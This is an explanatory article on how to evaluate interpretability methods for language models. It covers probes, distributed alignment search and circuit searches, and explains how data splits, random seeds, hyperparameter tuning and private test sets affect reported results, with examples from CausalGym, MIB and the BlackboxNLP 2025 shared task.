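# Development sets and random seeds in the evaluation of interpretability methods for language models

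## What is measured, and where chance and choice enter

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a language model does from the computations inside it. They train small classifiers to read a property out of the model's internal state, edit that state while the model runs, or search for the parts of the network that carry out a task. Each of these methods has settings that researchers must choose, and many include random steps. When one method beats another on a benchmark, the gap may come from the methods themselves, from how carefully each was tuned, or from luck. Two routine precautions help to tell these apart: choosing settings on a development set (examples that play no part in the final score) and repeating the run with different random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator).

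Neither precaution is universal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers who use such classifiers to report how stable their findings are across seeds and data splits. They also observe that few comparisons between variants of the sparse autoencoder, a popular method, rigorously account for variation between seeds.

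### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, which process the sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. The model holds a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. The vector at a particular layer and position is called an activation. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. A five-token sentence therefore yields thirty activations if we count one per token after each layer. A researcher who wants to know where the model stores some fact about the sentence must choose which of these activations to examine.

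A pair of sentence openings from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks, will serve as the example:

- The author near the senators → *is*
- The authors near the senators → *are*

The arrow marks the word that should come next. Both openings end in the plural noun "senators", so a model cannot get the verb right from the last noun alone. It has to carry forward from the second word whether the subject is singular or plural. Where does the model store that information, and in what form?

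A linear probe is the simplest way to look. The researcher collects activations from one layer and position over many such sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and fits a classifier of the form

probability of plural = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·h + c)))

Here h is the activation, a is a vector of weights, c is a constant, and a·h is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add). Fitting finds the a and c that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The fitted probe separates singular from plural along the direction of a.

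The difference-in-means method computes a direction without any fitting. It subtracts the mean activation of the singular sentences from that of the plural sentences: a = μ(plural) − μ(singular).

If the probe classifies every sentence correctly, the subject's number is present in the activation, but later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues stress. To test whether they do, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output. In an interchange intervention, the model processes one sentence, the base, while part of its internal state is set to the value it would have had on another sentence, the source. With "The author…" as the base and "The authors…" as the source, a successful intervention makes the model continue the singular sentence with "are".

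Copying the whole activation across would carry over everything that differs between the two runs. The one-dimensional version changes only the component along a single direction a:

new activation = f(b) + [f(s)·a − f(b)·a] a

where f(b) and f(s) are the activations on base and source, and a has length 1. Take an activation of just two numbers, with f(b) = (5, 5), f(s) = (−2, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8). The base scores 7 along a and the source scores 2. The difference is −5, so the new activation is (5, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). It now scores 2 along a, as the source does, and at right angles to a nothing has moved.

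The result of a swap depends on the direction along which it is made. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a toy network whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. The network solves its task perfectly, but swapping the value of one unit at a time gave wrong outputs, as if the network did not represent the two inputs separately. When they undid the rotation and made the same swaps along the new axes, every output was correct.

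Their method for finding such directions is distributed alignment search (DAS). In the one-dimensional form that Arora and colleagues use, DAS starts from a random vector a, performs the intervention above, and computes how much probability the model now gives to the source's answer ("are"). Gradient descent then adjusts a to raise that probability, while the language model's weights stay frozen. DAS has an advantage in any test that scores the effect on the model's output, because it optimises that output directly, while a probe and a difference in means are computed without using it.

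Arora and colleagues measure that effect with the log odds-ratio:

log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p′(are) / p′(is)) ]

where p is the model's probability before the intervention and p′ after it. If the model gives "is" 0.6 and "are" 0.1 at first, and "is" 0.2 and "are" 0.4 afterwards, the value is log(6 × 2), about 2.5. An intervention with no effect scores zero.

Circuit searches and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) return something other than a single direction. A circuit search scores the model's components, or the connections between them, by how much the output depends on each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The result is a circuit, a subgraph of the network that supposedly carries out the task. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations, without labels, and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A researcher then searches the dictionary for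 an entry that is active on, say, plural subjects.

### Three sets of examples, and what a seed controls

A careful evaluation uses separate training, development and test sets. The method learns its direction, dictionary or circuit from the training set. ("Training" here means training the interpretability method; the language model was usually trained long before.) Hyperparameters, such as the strength of the probe's penalty, the learning rate of DAS or the layer to examine, have to be set before that learning begins. The researcher tries several values and keeps whichever does best on the development set, also called the validation set. The test set is used to compute the score reported in the paper and should not influence anything before that. Some hyperparameters are easy to overlook. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuits and for methods like DAS,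 point out that the importance threshold above which a component is included in a circuit is also a hyperparameter.

Chance enters through the random number generator. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule, starting from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence and, on the same software and hardware, nearly always the same result. Some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, so rounding errors differ slightly between runs even with the same seed. The seed's value is arbitrary, and its effect depends on which steps of the experiment use the random numbers.

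| Random step | What changes with a new seed | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | Which sentences a template or corpus supplies | Every method |
| Split | Which examples go into the training, development and test sets | Every method |
| Initial values | Where the method's own learning starts | DAS, multi-layer probes, SAEs |
| Order of training examples | The path that learning takes | Anything that learns in small batches |
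| Random controls | The random direction or arbitrary labels that serve as a baseline | Any score relative to such a baseline |
| Training of the SAE | The dictionary itself | Any method that picks SAE features |
| Training of the language model | The object under study | Every method, if somebody retrains the model |

Chance enters some methods in fewer places than others. A linear probe's loss, the quantity that fitting minimises, is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. If the loss includes the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights, it has exactly one minimum, and a solver that runs to convergence reaches it from any starting point. Such a probe therefore has no initialisation variance. The documentation for scikit-learn's `sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression`, a standard Python implementation, is consistent with this. It lists only one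 use for the seed, which is to shuffle the data for three of the available solvers.

That guarantee holds only if the solver converges and the loss includes a penalty on large weights. A solver that stops early may stop at a slightly different point for each shuffle of the training data. Without a penalty, the loss may have no lowest point. When activations have more dimensions than there are training sentences, as they often do, a probe can usually separate the classes perfectly and then keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights. Even a fully converged probe changes when the training sentences change, because its loss depends on them.

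Adding a hidden layer to the probe makes its training objective non-convex. In `MLPClassifier`, scikit-learn's tool for multi-layer probes, a single seed determines the initial weights, the sampling of batches and, if training stops early based on held-out data, the split used to decide when to stop. Changing the seed therefore changes all of these together.

DAS is not convex either, because the loss depends on the direction through all the layers of the language model above the intervention. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, describe how different starting points and different random samples during training can lead gradient descent to different local minima in neural networks. Comparing DAS directions between seeds takes some care, though, because two seeds may return opposite vectors that define exactly the same intervention. Replacing a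 with −a in the formula above changes nothing, since the two minus signs cancel.

Difference-in-means has no random step once the sentences are chosen. Circuit searches that score connections by a fixed formula also have none, unless they build their comparison inputs at random. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) do this in some experiments in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by adding random noise to the model's input vectors. Other circuit searches use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, so their results can also depend on the starting point.

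A reader who learns only that a result is an average over three seeds therefore does not yet know what varied. Recent papers differ a good deal here:

- In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a three-seed replication uses each seed for both the train/test split and the probe's initial weights, so the reported spread mixes the two. The authors want the mixture, since their decision rule concerns the probe's accuracy as a whole. In their other runs they never set the initialisation seed at all.
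- The seeds in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent correctness, control the splits for its probes. For its interventions, DAS among them, the paper keeps a single seed and relies on a large held-out sample.
- *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, reports standard deviations over three seeds. The seed reached the initial weights but not the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order.

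The last paper acknowledges the gap and treats its figures as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. That is right on average over possible orders, although a particular order could give a wider spread than most. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used a cleaner design, with separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order, and ran many combinations. This made it possible to measure how much each contributed to the variation, and the two contributions were comparable.

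### Noise and selection bias

Repetition deals with one kind of error and leaves another untouched. Take two probe settings, A and B, whose true accuracy is the same, 80%. On any one development set each of them scores either 78 or 82, with equal chance and independently of the other. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| A | B | Score of the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 78 | 78 |
| 78 | 82 | 82 |
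| 82 | 78 | 82 |
| 82 | 82 | 82 |

Suppose two settings, A and B, both have a true score of 80, but on any one development set each is equally likely to score 78 or 82, independently of the other. These errors are noise, and they cancel out when A's score is averaged over enough new development sets. If a researcher instead reports the higher of the two scores each time, the average approaches 81, however often the procedure is repeated. This selection bias grows with the number of settings: with ten equally good ones, the highest score is 82 in all but one case in 1,024. On a new test set that played no part in the choice, the selected setting again averages 80.

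More repetition can help if it comes before choosing a setting. Averaging each setting's results over several runs reduces the noise, so luck has less effect on the choice. But this reduces only the noise from whatever varies between runs. Rerunning A and B with ten seeds on the same development set averages out the effect of the seeds, but not the effect of which sentences were chosen for that set.

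Researchers can also select among seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes such a case with image classifiers, in which the quarter of training runs that did best on one half of a test set beat the average by only 0.02% on the other half.

Researchers mostly measure noise with the standard deviation or the standard error, and an unlabelled "2.8 ± 0.2" could report either. Suppose DAS, run with five seeds, gives log odds-ratios of 2.6, 2.9, 2.7, 3.1 and 2.7, with a mean of 2.8. The standard deviation describes how far a typical run lies from the mean. The squared deviations add up to 0.16, dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.04, and the square root of that is 0.2. The standard error describes how far the mean itself is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square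 root of the number of runs, here 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. Extra seeds shrink the standard error towards zero because they make the estimate of the mean more precise, while the standard deviation settles at a fixed value because it measures how much the method's results vary between runs.

Both numbers measure only the variation caused by changing the seed. If all five runs used the same 100 test sentences, the standard error leaves out the variation from sampling those sentences, which can easily be larger. For a method that gets 80% of 100 independent sentences right, the standard error from the sentences alone is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, and a thousand seeds would not reduce it. A large test sample under one fixed seed, as in the interventions of *The Confidence Manifold*, gives a precise score for the direction that DAS happened to find, but no information about the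 directions it would have found from other starting points.

The bootstrap estimates how much a result varies with the choice of examples, without new data. Researchers draw n examples at random with replacement from the original set of n, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recompute the result. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the recomputed results estimates the standard error that comes from sampling the examples.

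The result depends on how much is recomputed. Keeping the fitted method and only averaging its test scores again takes less compute than repeating the whole method. Méloux and colleagues do the latter for circuits, resampling the data 100 times and rerunning the entire search on each new set. Circuits can't be averaged in the ordinary sense, so they compare the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each with 50 in common score 50/150, or one third.

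### Why the evidence comes from small models

This repetition takes computing time, which is the main reason so much of the evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. A benchmark has to fit every method separately for each layer, position, task and model. Arora and colleagues needed about 400 hours on graphics processors for their main comparison, which covered nine models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Using five seeds throughout would have taken about 2,000 hours. Circuits can require even more computation. Méloux and colleagues needed two runs of the model per connection per example to measure every connection's effect exactly, so they did this for only one task on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and used faster approximations elsewhere.

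Small open models also come with material that larger ones mostly lack. The Pythia series has ten models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained all of them on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points during training. Other researchers have since trained Pythia-style models several times with different seeds. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), training was broadly stable across those runs, with a few identifiable outliers.

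Conclusions from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Small models cannot do some tasks at all, and there is little sense in looking for the mechanism behind an ability that a model does not have. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gets 92% on a task about which of two names should complete a sentence, but 6% on simple multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition. They warn that even where a small model succeeds, it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from those of larger models with more training data.

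Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, which makes differences between sizes easier to interpret. However, Arora and colleagues caution that other training data might produce other mechanisms. Each size in the original series also comes from a single training run. Rerunning a probe or DAS on that model a hundred times measures only how much the method's results vary on one set of weights. It does not show whether a second model trained with the same recipe but a different seed would give the same result.

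## Dividing the data into training, development and test sets

A good test score is evidence about performance on new examples only if the test examples are new. This is hard to ensure because most interpretability datasets are generated from templates. A program fills the slots of a sentence pattern with words from short lists, so two sentences that look different can be nearly the same example.

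### What makes an example new

Suppose a researcher fills the template "The [noun] near the [plural noun]" with 20 nouns in the first slot, each in singular and plural form, and 20 nouns in the second, which gives 40 × 20 = 800 examples. The researcher shuffles them, uses 600 for training and 200 for testing, and fits a linear probe to predict the subject's number from the activation at the second word.

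Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so the activation at "author" doesn't depend on what comes after it. If every noun is a single token, the 800 sentences contain only 40 distinct activations, and after a random shuffle practically all 40 are in the training set. A linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, to 40 vectors of 512 numbers, so it could score 100% on the 200 test sentences by memorising the label of each word.

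Keeping five of the 20 subject nouns out of training altogether, in both forms, would expose that probe. Researchers can hold out data at several levels, and each level catches a different kind of overfitting:

| What is new in the test set | Example for subject number | Overfitting it can expose | Overfitting it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the same templates | A new combination of the same nouns | Memorised sentences | Reliance on particular words |
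| Words | Nouns absent from training | A direction that only identifies certain nouns | Reliance on the sentence pattern |
| Templates | "The author that the senators met" | Reliance on one position or phrase | A direction that only affects "is" and "are" |
| Task | Choosing "himself" or "themselves" | A direction tied to one kind of answer | Reliance on quirks of template sentences |
| Distribution | Sentences from newspapers | Reliance on those quirks | Reliance on anything both sources share |

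A drop in score is easiest to interpret in the first two rows. If a probe works on "author" but fails on "doctor" in the same pattern, it has probably overfitted. With a new template or task, the score may drop even if the method described the original mechanism correctly, because the language model may use a different mechanism for the new case. Circuit searches can return different circuits for different templates. With a new distribution, the language model itself may fail at the task, leaving no successful mechanism to find. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues concentrates on model-task pairs where the model gets at least 75% right. It makes sense to check the model's accuracy in the same way on every new test set.

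How much the test set should differ from the training set depends on the claim. To claim that a direction carries the subject's number in one template, researchers need to test it on new words. If they extend the claim to English in general, they need to test it on every row of the table, with more than one example of each.

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024), separates two of these levels. It tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city, in prompts like "Paris is on the continent of". One set of splits holds out entities, so the test cities do not appear in the training data. Another holds out contexts, the prompt templates around the entity. A method that does well on new cities but badly on new contexts has probably learned something about the wording of the prompts.

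Testing a method on held-out data won't reveal whether it computes the answer by itself. Two entries in a competition built on MIB added non-linear functions to DAS. In their report on the competition, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) warn that methods this flexible may find variables that the language model doesn't have. For example, a small network that has learned to recognise plurals will still recognise them in new words and templates, even if the language model doesn't represent number.

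The development set should differ from the training set in the same ways the test set does. If the development sentences share nouns with the training set but the test sentences do not, tuning will favour probes that memorise nouns, such as one with too weak a regularisation penalty. The researcher will then discover the problem only from the test score, when it is too late to choose a different probe.

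### Duplicates, swapped pairs and grouped splits

Programs often draw sentences from a template at random without checking for repeats. With 800 possible sentences and 600 training draws, about 53% of the test draws will also appear word for word in the training set. Removing exact duplicates is easy, but the shared activations described above will remain.

Interventions add another kind of overlap because they use pairs of sentences. A researcher can make two examples from "The author…" and "The authors…", one with the singular sentence as the base and one with the plural. Having both helps in training, since the direction has to work both ways. But the two examples contain the same pair of activations, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, DAS is tested on activations it was trained on, with only their order changed.

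Even when both examples in a swapped pair are in the test set, they do not count as two independent examples. Suppose a method gets 90% right on 100 test examples made from 50 swapped pairs. If success in one direction is independent of success in the other, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3.0 percentage points. If the two always succeed or fail together, the test set effectively has 50 examples and the standard error is 4.2 points. The actual standard error is usually between these values. A bootstrap accounts for this dependence only if it resamples whole pairs rather than single examples.

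A grouped split solves these problems. The researcher labels each example by what the sets should not share, such as the subject noun, the template or the original pair, and assigns all examples with the same label to the same set. Scikit-learn's `GroupShuffleSplit` can make this split. Pairs are harder to group because one sentence may be the source for many different bases. If shared sentences link all the pairs together, they form a single group that cannot be split. It is simpler to divide the sentences first and then form pairs only within each set.

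Grouping reduces the amount of usable data. An intervention at the end of the sentence can depend on both nouns, so both nouns in a test sentence need to be new. Holding out five of the 20 nouns in each slot leaves 30 × 15 = 450 training sentences and 10 × 5 = 50 test sentences. The other 300 sentences combine a training noun with a held-out noun and belong in neither set.

### How large a development set must be

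Fifty examples are very few for choosing between settings. If a setting's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 50 independent examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.95 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

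A comparison of two settings has noise from both. If each setting were tested on separate examples, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times the standard error for one setting, or 6.0 points with 50 examples and 1.3 with 1,000. Under the usual threshold of two standard errors, a difference would have to reach about 12 points with 50 examples and 2.7 with 1,000 to be distinguishable from noise.

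Researchers normally test both settings on the same examples. This helps the comparison because only examples on which the settings disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose setting A's true accuracy is 90% and setting B's is 88%, a two-point difference that arises because A alone is right on 6% of examples and B alone on 4%.

With 50 examples, the researcher expects three disagreements in favour of A and two in favour of B, but picks B about one time in three, either because B comes out ahead by chance or because it wins a coin toss after a tie. With 1,000 examples, the researcher expects 60 disagreements in favour of A and 40 in favour of B, and picks B only about 2% of the time.

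The small set cannot give clear evidence even if all five disagreements favor A. If the settings were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. Five out of five would then favor the same setting 6% of the time, and six out of six 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, A therefore needs a net lead of at least six examples, which is 12 percentage points on a set of 50. With 1,000 examples and about 100 disagreements, a lead of roughly 20 examples, or two percentage points, is enough.

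Let q be the share of examples on which two settings disagree, and d the difference in accuracy that matters. It takes about 4q/d² examples for d to equal two standard errors, which is 1,000 examples when q = 0.1 and d = 0.02. Because the measured difference varies from sample to sample, a true difference of two points would reach two standard errors only about half the time with 1,000 examples. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 2,000. Detecting a difference of half a point takes sixteen times as many examples as detecting one of two points.

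A researcher still has to choose a setting, and picking the one with the higher score is reasonable even when the evidence is weak. But with 50 examples it makes sense to try few settings and to keep a standard default unless another option scores much higher. Cross-validation can also help. It divides the training and development examples into, say, five parts and fits the method five times, each time scoring it on the part left out, so every example is used for both fitting and scoring. With 160 examples in all, this reduces the standard error at a score of 90% from 4.2 points to about 2.4, but it requires five fits for every setting.

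### The four sets of MIB

MIB provides the clearest example of these choices in interpretability, since each of its main tasks has four sets of examples. Besides the training and validation sets, there is a public test set for checking progress and a private one, which researchers never see, for the leaderboard score. Arad and colleagues list the sizes, to which the last column adds the standard error that an accuracy of 90% would have on the validation set:

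| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Science questions, easy (ARC) | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 | 1.3 |
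| Science questions, hard (ARC) | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 | 1.7 |

For RAVEL, MIB has 100,000 training examples, 16,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

In IOI, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and must continue "John gave an apple to" with "Mary". MCQA asks questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as what colour a box is after stating that it is brown. IOI has 200 times as many validation examples as MCQA, which makes the noise about 14 times larger for MCQA if single examples vary equally. The private MCQA test has 50 questions, so, like the validation set, it can't separate methods whose scores are close.

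The private IOI test also holds out words, which is the second level in the table of held-out data. Its names and objects appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so a direction that depends on particular names should do worse on the private test than on the public one. The sentences still have the familiar IOI form, so the private score is not evidence about other ways of expressing the same relation.

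Researchers upload their results to a page on Hugging Face to get a score on MIB's private examples. For circuits, they submit either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine circuits with size limits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the network. For directions in activation space, they submit the trained transformation, its inverse and the dimensions that supposedly hold the variable, along with code if the method is new. MIB then runs the language model on the private examples.

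### Public and private scores in the 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Under the rules on its *Shared Task* page, the organisers scored all entries on the private test set. Four teams submitted ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits.

The circuit scores start from faithfulness, which compares a circuit C with the full network N:

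faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for a contrasting input, and ∅ is the empty circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that reduce m. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

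Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, published public and private scores side by side. They tested whether combining several circuit searches works better than using one. Their baseline was the strongest of MIB's fast methods, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients. They also used edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep, and started it from the baseline's scores. In each cell of the table below, the public CPR comes first and the private CPR second:

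| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.85 / 1.89 | 1.63 / 1.73 | 1.16 / 1.15 | 1.55 / 1.59 |
| Edge pruning | 2.22 / 2.37 | 1.62 / 1.71 | 0.99 / 1.16 | 1.61 / 1.75 |
| Average of three fast methods | 2.06 / 2.11 | 1.83 / 1.88 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 1.63 / 1.59 |
| Average of all four | 2.23 / 2.43 | 1.83 / 1.88 | 1.22 / 1.19 | 1.76 / 1.83 |

The winning combination did slightly better on the private test than on the public one, and its mean CMD was 0.03 on both. Unseen names and objects did not lower any IOI score, which may be due more to the nature of circuits than to the care these researchers took. A circuit is a list of connections with no obvious place to store particular names, whereas a direction learned by DAS could depend on them. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that they copied the public baselines from the MIB paper and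 could not reproduce them exactly, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

Edge pruning and the average of three fast methods swapped ranks between the public and private tests, mostly because of MCQA, where they tied on the public test and were 0.37 apart on the private one. With 50 questions in each set, noise can be expected to cause reversals like this.

The team tuned edge pruning on the validation sets by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. The listed options allow about 17,500 combinations, far more than can be distinguished with 50 MCQA questions. On MCQA, the tuned method scored below the baseline on the public test and matched it on the private one.

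The larger drop in the competition came earlier, between validation and the public test. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, looked for better ways to assemble a circuit once every connection has a score. The usual greedy procedure works backwards from the output and adds the highest-scoring connections. They tried replacing it with integer linear programming, which finds the best-scoring set of connections under a size limit. They also used the bootstrap to drop connections whose scores changed sign between resamples, and tried a quota for connections with positive scores. For each metric, they chose a combination of these methods on the validation sets and reported its results on the public test.

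Across six combinations of model and task, the chosen method beat the greedy procedure by an average of 0.15 CPR on the validation set, but by only 0.02 on the public test set. Average CMD improved by 0.0035 on the validation set but worsened by 0.0013 on the public test set. The validation results alone would have made the new methods look considerably better than they were.

Selection bias probably doesn't fully explain the lost CPR gain. Part of the loss was on IOI with GPT-2, where the gain fell from 0.25 to 0.02. If the team used all 10,000 validation examples for this task, choosing among four options should have added very little bias. The greedy baseline, which the team did not select, also fell, from 2.93 to 2.49. The two sets, or the way the team used them, must therefore have differed by more than chance.

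MCQA again looks unstable in Nikankin and colleagues' tuning results. When they increased the number of bootstrap resamples from 5 to 10 and then 15, CPR for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA fell from 1.39 to 1.25 and then 1.08. In the other five combinations of model and task, it changed by about 5% at most. More resamples may be worse for MCQA, but 50 questions are too few to tell.

Their public and private scores can't be compared directly. On the public IOI test with GPT-2, they measured 2.49 for the greedy baseline, while the MIB paper's best score for the same family of methods is 1.85. This gap suggests that the two groups ran or scored the method differently. It is much bigger than any difference between public and private scores in the table above.

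The baselines in the competition's own report need similar caution. Arad and colleagues label all their circuit scores as private, but their baseline scores on IOI, 1.85 and 1.63, match MIB's public ones. Mondorf and colleagues give the private baseline scores as 1.89 and 1.73. This small difference changes how the entry by Nikankin and colleagues compares with the baseline. The entry scored 1.89 and 1.71 on the private test, which ties the private baseline on the first score and falls slightly below it on the second, although both scores are slightly above the baseline printed in the report.

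The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. BlackboxNLP announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability in interpretability for its 2026 edition, with a Reproducibility Challenge.

### What a private test costs

A private test set slows research down. On MIB, each attempt means preparing files, uploading them and waiting in a queue, so the benchmark also has a public test set for everyday use. Researchers also depend on the host to keep its computers running and to have software that accepts their method, and they cannot rerun the evaluation to look for mistakes. The mismatch in the baselines is visible only because one team published the leaderboard's scores alongside those from the public test set.

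Keeping a test set private also protects it less as submissions accumulate, because each score reveals a little about the hidden examples. A team that submits many variants and keeps the best has used the private test set as a development set. A host can slow this by limiting submissions or rounding scores, but both make the leaderboard less useful to honest participants.

People who build language model benchmarks have more experience with leaks, but they worry mainly that a model may have trained on the published questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, never publishes its test split and keeps 672 further items in reserve to replace it if it leaks. It also releases a validation split. If a model does much better on that split than on the hidden test, *NitiBench+* treats it as having seen the released questions. This inference depends on the two splits being equally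 hard, so *NitiBench+* drew them to be alike and checked them on 13 models.

Without such a check, a gap is hard to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use external tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. With halves of this size, the standard error of the gap can be as large as 3.2 points for a single model. All the models are also tested on the same two halves, so if the public half happens to be easier, nearly every gap will be positive even without contamination. *MCP-Atlas* therefore treats the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of contamination.

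For tasks built from templates, the host can avoid much of the leakage by generating a new test set after submissions close. An AIcrowd contest on small, randomly initialised networks does this, according to *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a thread on its forum. Prizes depend only on new networks generated from seeds that the organisers have not used before.

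## Tuning each method on the development set

Researchers tend to tune a new method carefully but run the older methods they compare it with on default settings. The comparison then reflects differences in tuning effort as well as in the quality of the methods. CausalGym shows how much tuning can matter, because Arora and colleagues published the scores from their search for good settings as well as the final results.

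### CausalGym's tasks and data

Arora and colleagues took 28 of their 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, an earlier set of grammar tests for language models, and added one about the gender of pronouns. In four tasks, a verb or pronoun has to agree with an earlier noun, as in the example of the author and the senators. Seven test words that need a particular context, such as "any", which normally follows a negation. The other 18 involve longer structures, such as sentences that are easy to misread at first ("While the students dressed the comedian…").

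Each SyntaxGym test has fewer than 50 items, which is too few to train on, so Arora and colleagues turned the tests into templates and mixed words from different items. For each task they drew 200 training pairs and added the same pairs with base and source swapped, which makes 400 examples. They drew 50 test pairs, or 100 examples after swapping, and redrew any pair that contained a sentence from the training set. They drew the development set the same way with a different seed, and also kept it separate from the training set. They don't describe checking for overlap between the development and test sets, so those two may share some sentences.

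Arora and colleagues have released all three sets exactly as they used them. The development set has 2,900 examples across the 29 tasks, the same number as the test set.

The overall score is based on the log odds-ratio. For each layer, it uses the template region, such as the subject or the verb, with the largest effect, then averages over layers and tasks.

### What the search changed

Arora and colleagues compared seven methods and tuned three of them: DAS, the linear probe and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. They ran the search only on the three smallest Pythia models. The search took about 25 hours of computing, while the main comparison took 400.

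| Method and setting | 14M | 31M | 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, learning rate 0.001 | 1.63 | 3.83 | 5.57 |
| DAS, 0.005 | 3.91 | 6.04 | 7.55 |
| DAS, 0.01 | 4.02 | 5.87 | 7.75 |
| Probe, no penalty | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Probe, L2 penalty of 1 | 1.09 | 2.03 | 1.87 |
| Probe, 10 | 1.18 | 2.22 | 2.08 |
| Probe, 100 | 1.15 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Probe, 1,000 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 2.70 |
| Probe, 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
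| PCA, first component | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| PCA, average of two | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| PCA, average of five | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

An L2 penalty is the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights. All the probes in the table include a constant term.

Earlier work had mostly trained DAS with a learning rate of 0.001. With 400 examples in batches of four, DAS takes 100 steps, which is too few at that rate. At 0.005, it passed the final score of the 0.001 runs after 25 steps on all three models. A longer run at 0.001 might have closed much of the gap, so the learning rate and the number of steps are best tuned together. The best rate on two of the models was 0.01, the highest tried, so an even higher rate might do better.

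DAS beats the probe at all of these learning rates, so tuning changed only the size of its lead. On the 14M model, the best probe trails DAS by 0.45 at the old rate and by 2.73 at the new one.

Tuning the probe's penalty reversed the order of the probe and the difference in means. The difference in means has nothing to tune except where to apply it, and it scored 1.04, 1.80 and 2.12 on the test set for the three models. The probe scored lower on all three without a penalty, though by only 0.03 on the 31M model, and higher on all three with its best penalty. A researcher who left out the penalty would have concluded that the difference in means works better than the probe.

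Arora and colleagues leave open why the L2 penalty helps. Part of the answer follows from the mathematics. Under a very strong penalty the weights stay close to zero, so the probe gives every sentence a probability of about one half. The direction of the weights then depends only on the first step that fitting would take from zero, which is proportional to

Σ (y − ½) h

where y is 1 for a plural sentence and 0 for a singular one. If there are equally many of each, this sum points in the direction μ(plural) − μ(singular), which is the difference in means. Raising the penalty therefore moves the probe from a direction that exploits any detail separating the training labels towards the difference in means. The scores fit this: with a penalty of 10,000, the probe on the 14M model gets 1.05, almost the same as the difference in means. The best probes lie between the two extremes, and the mathematics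 does not explain why.

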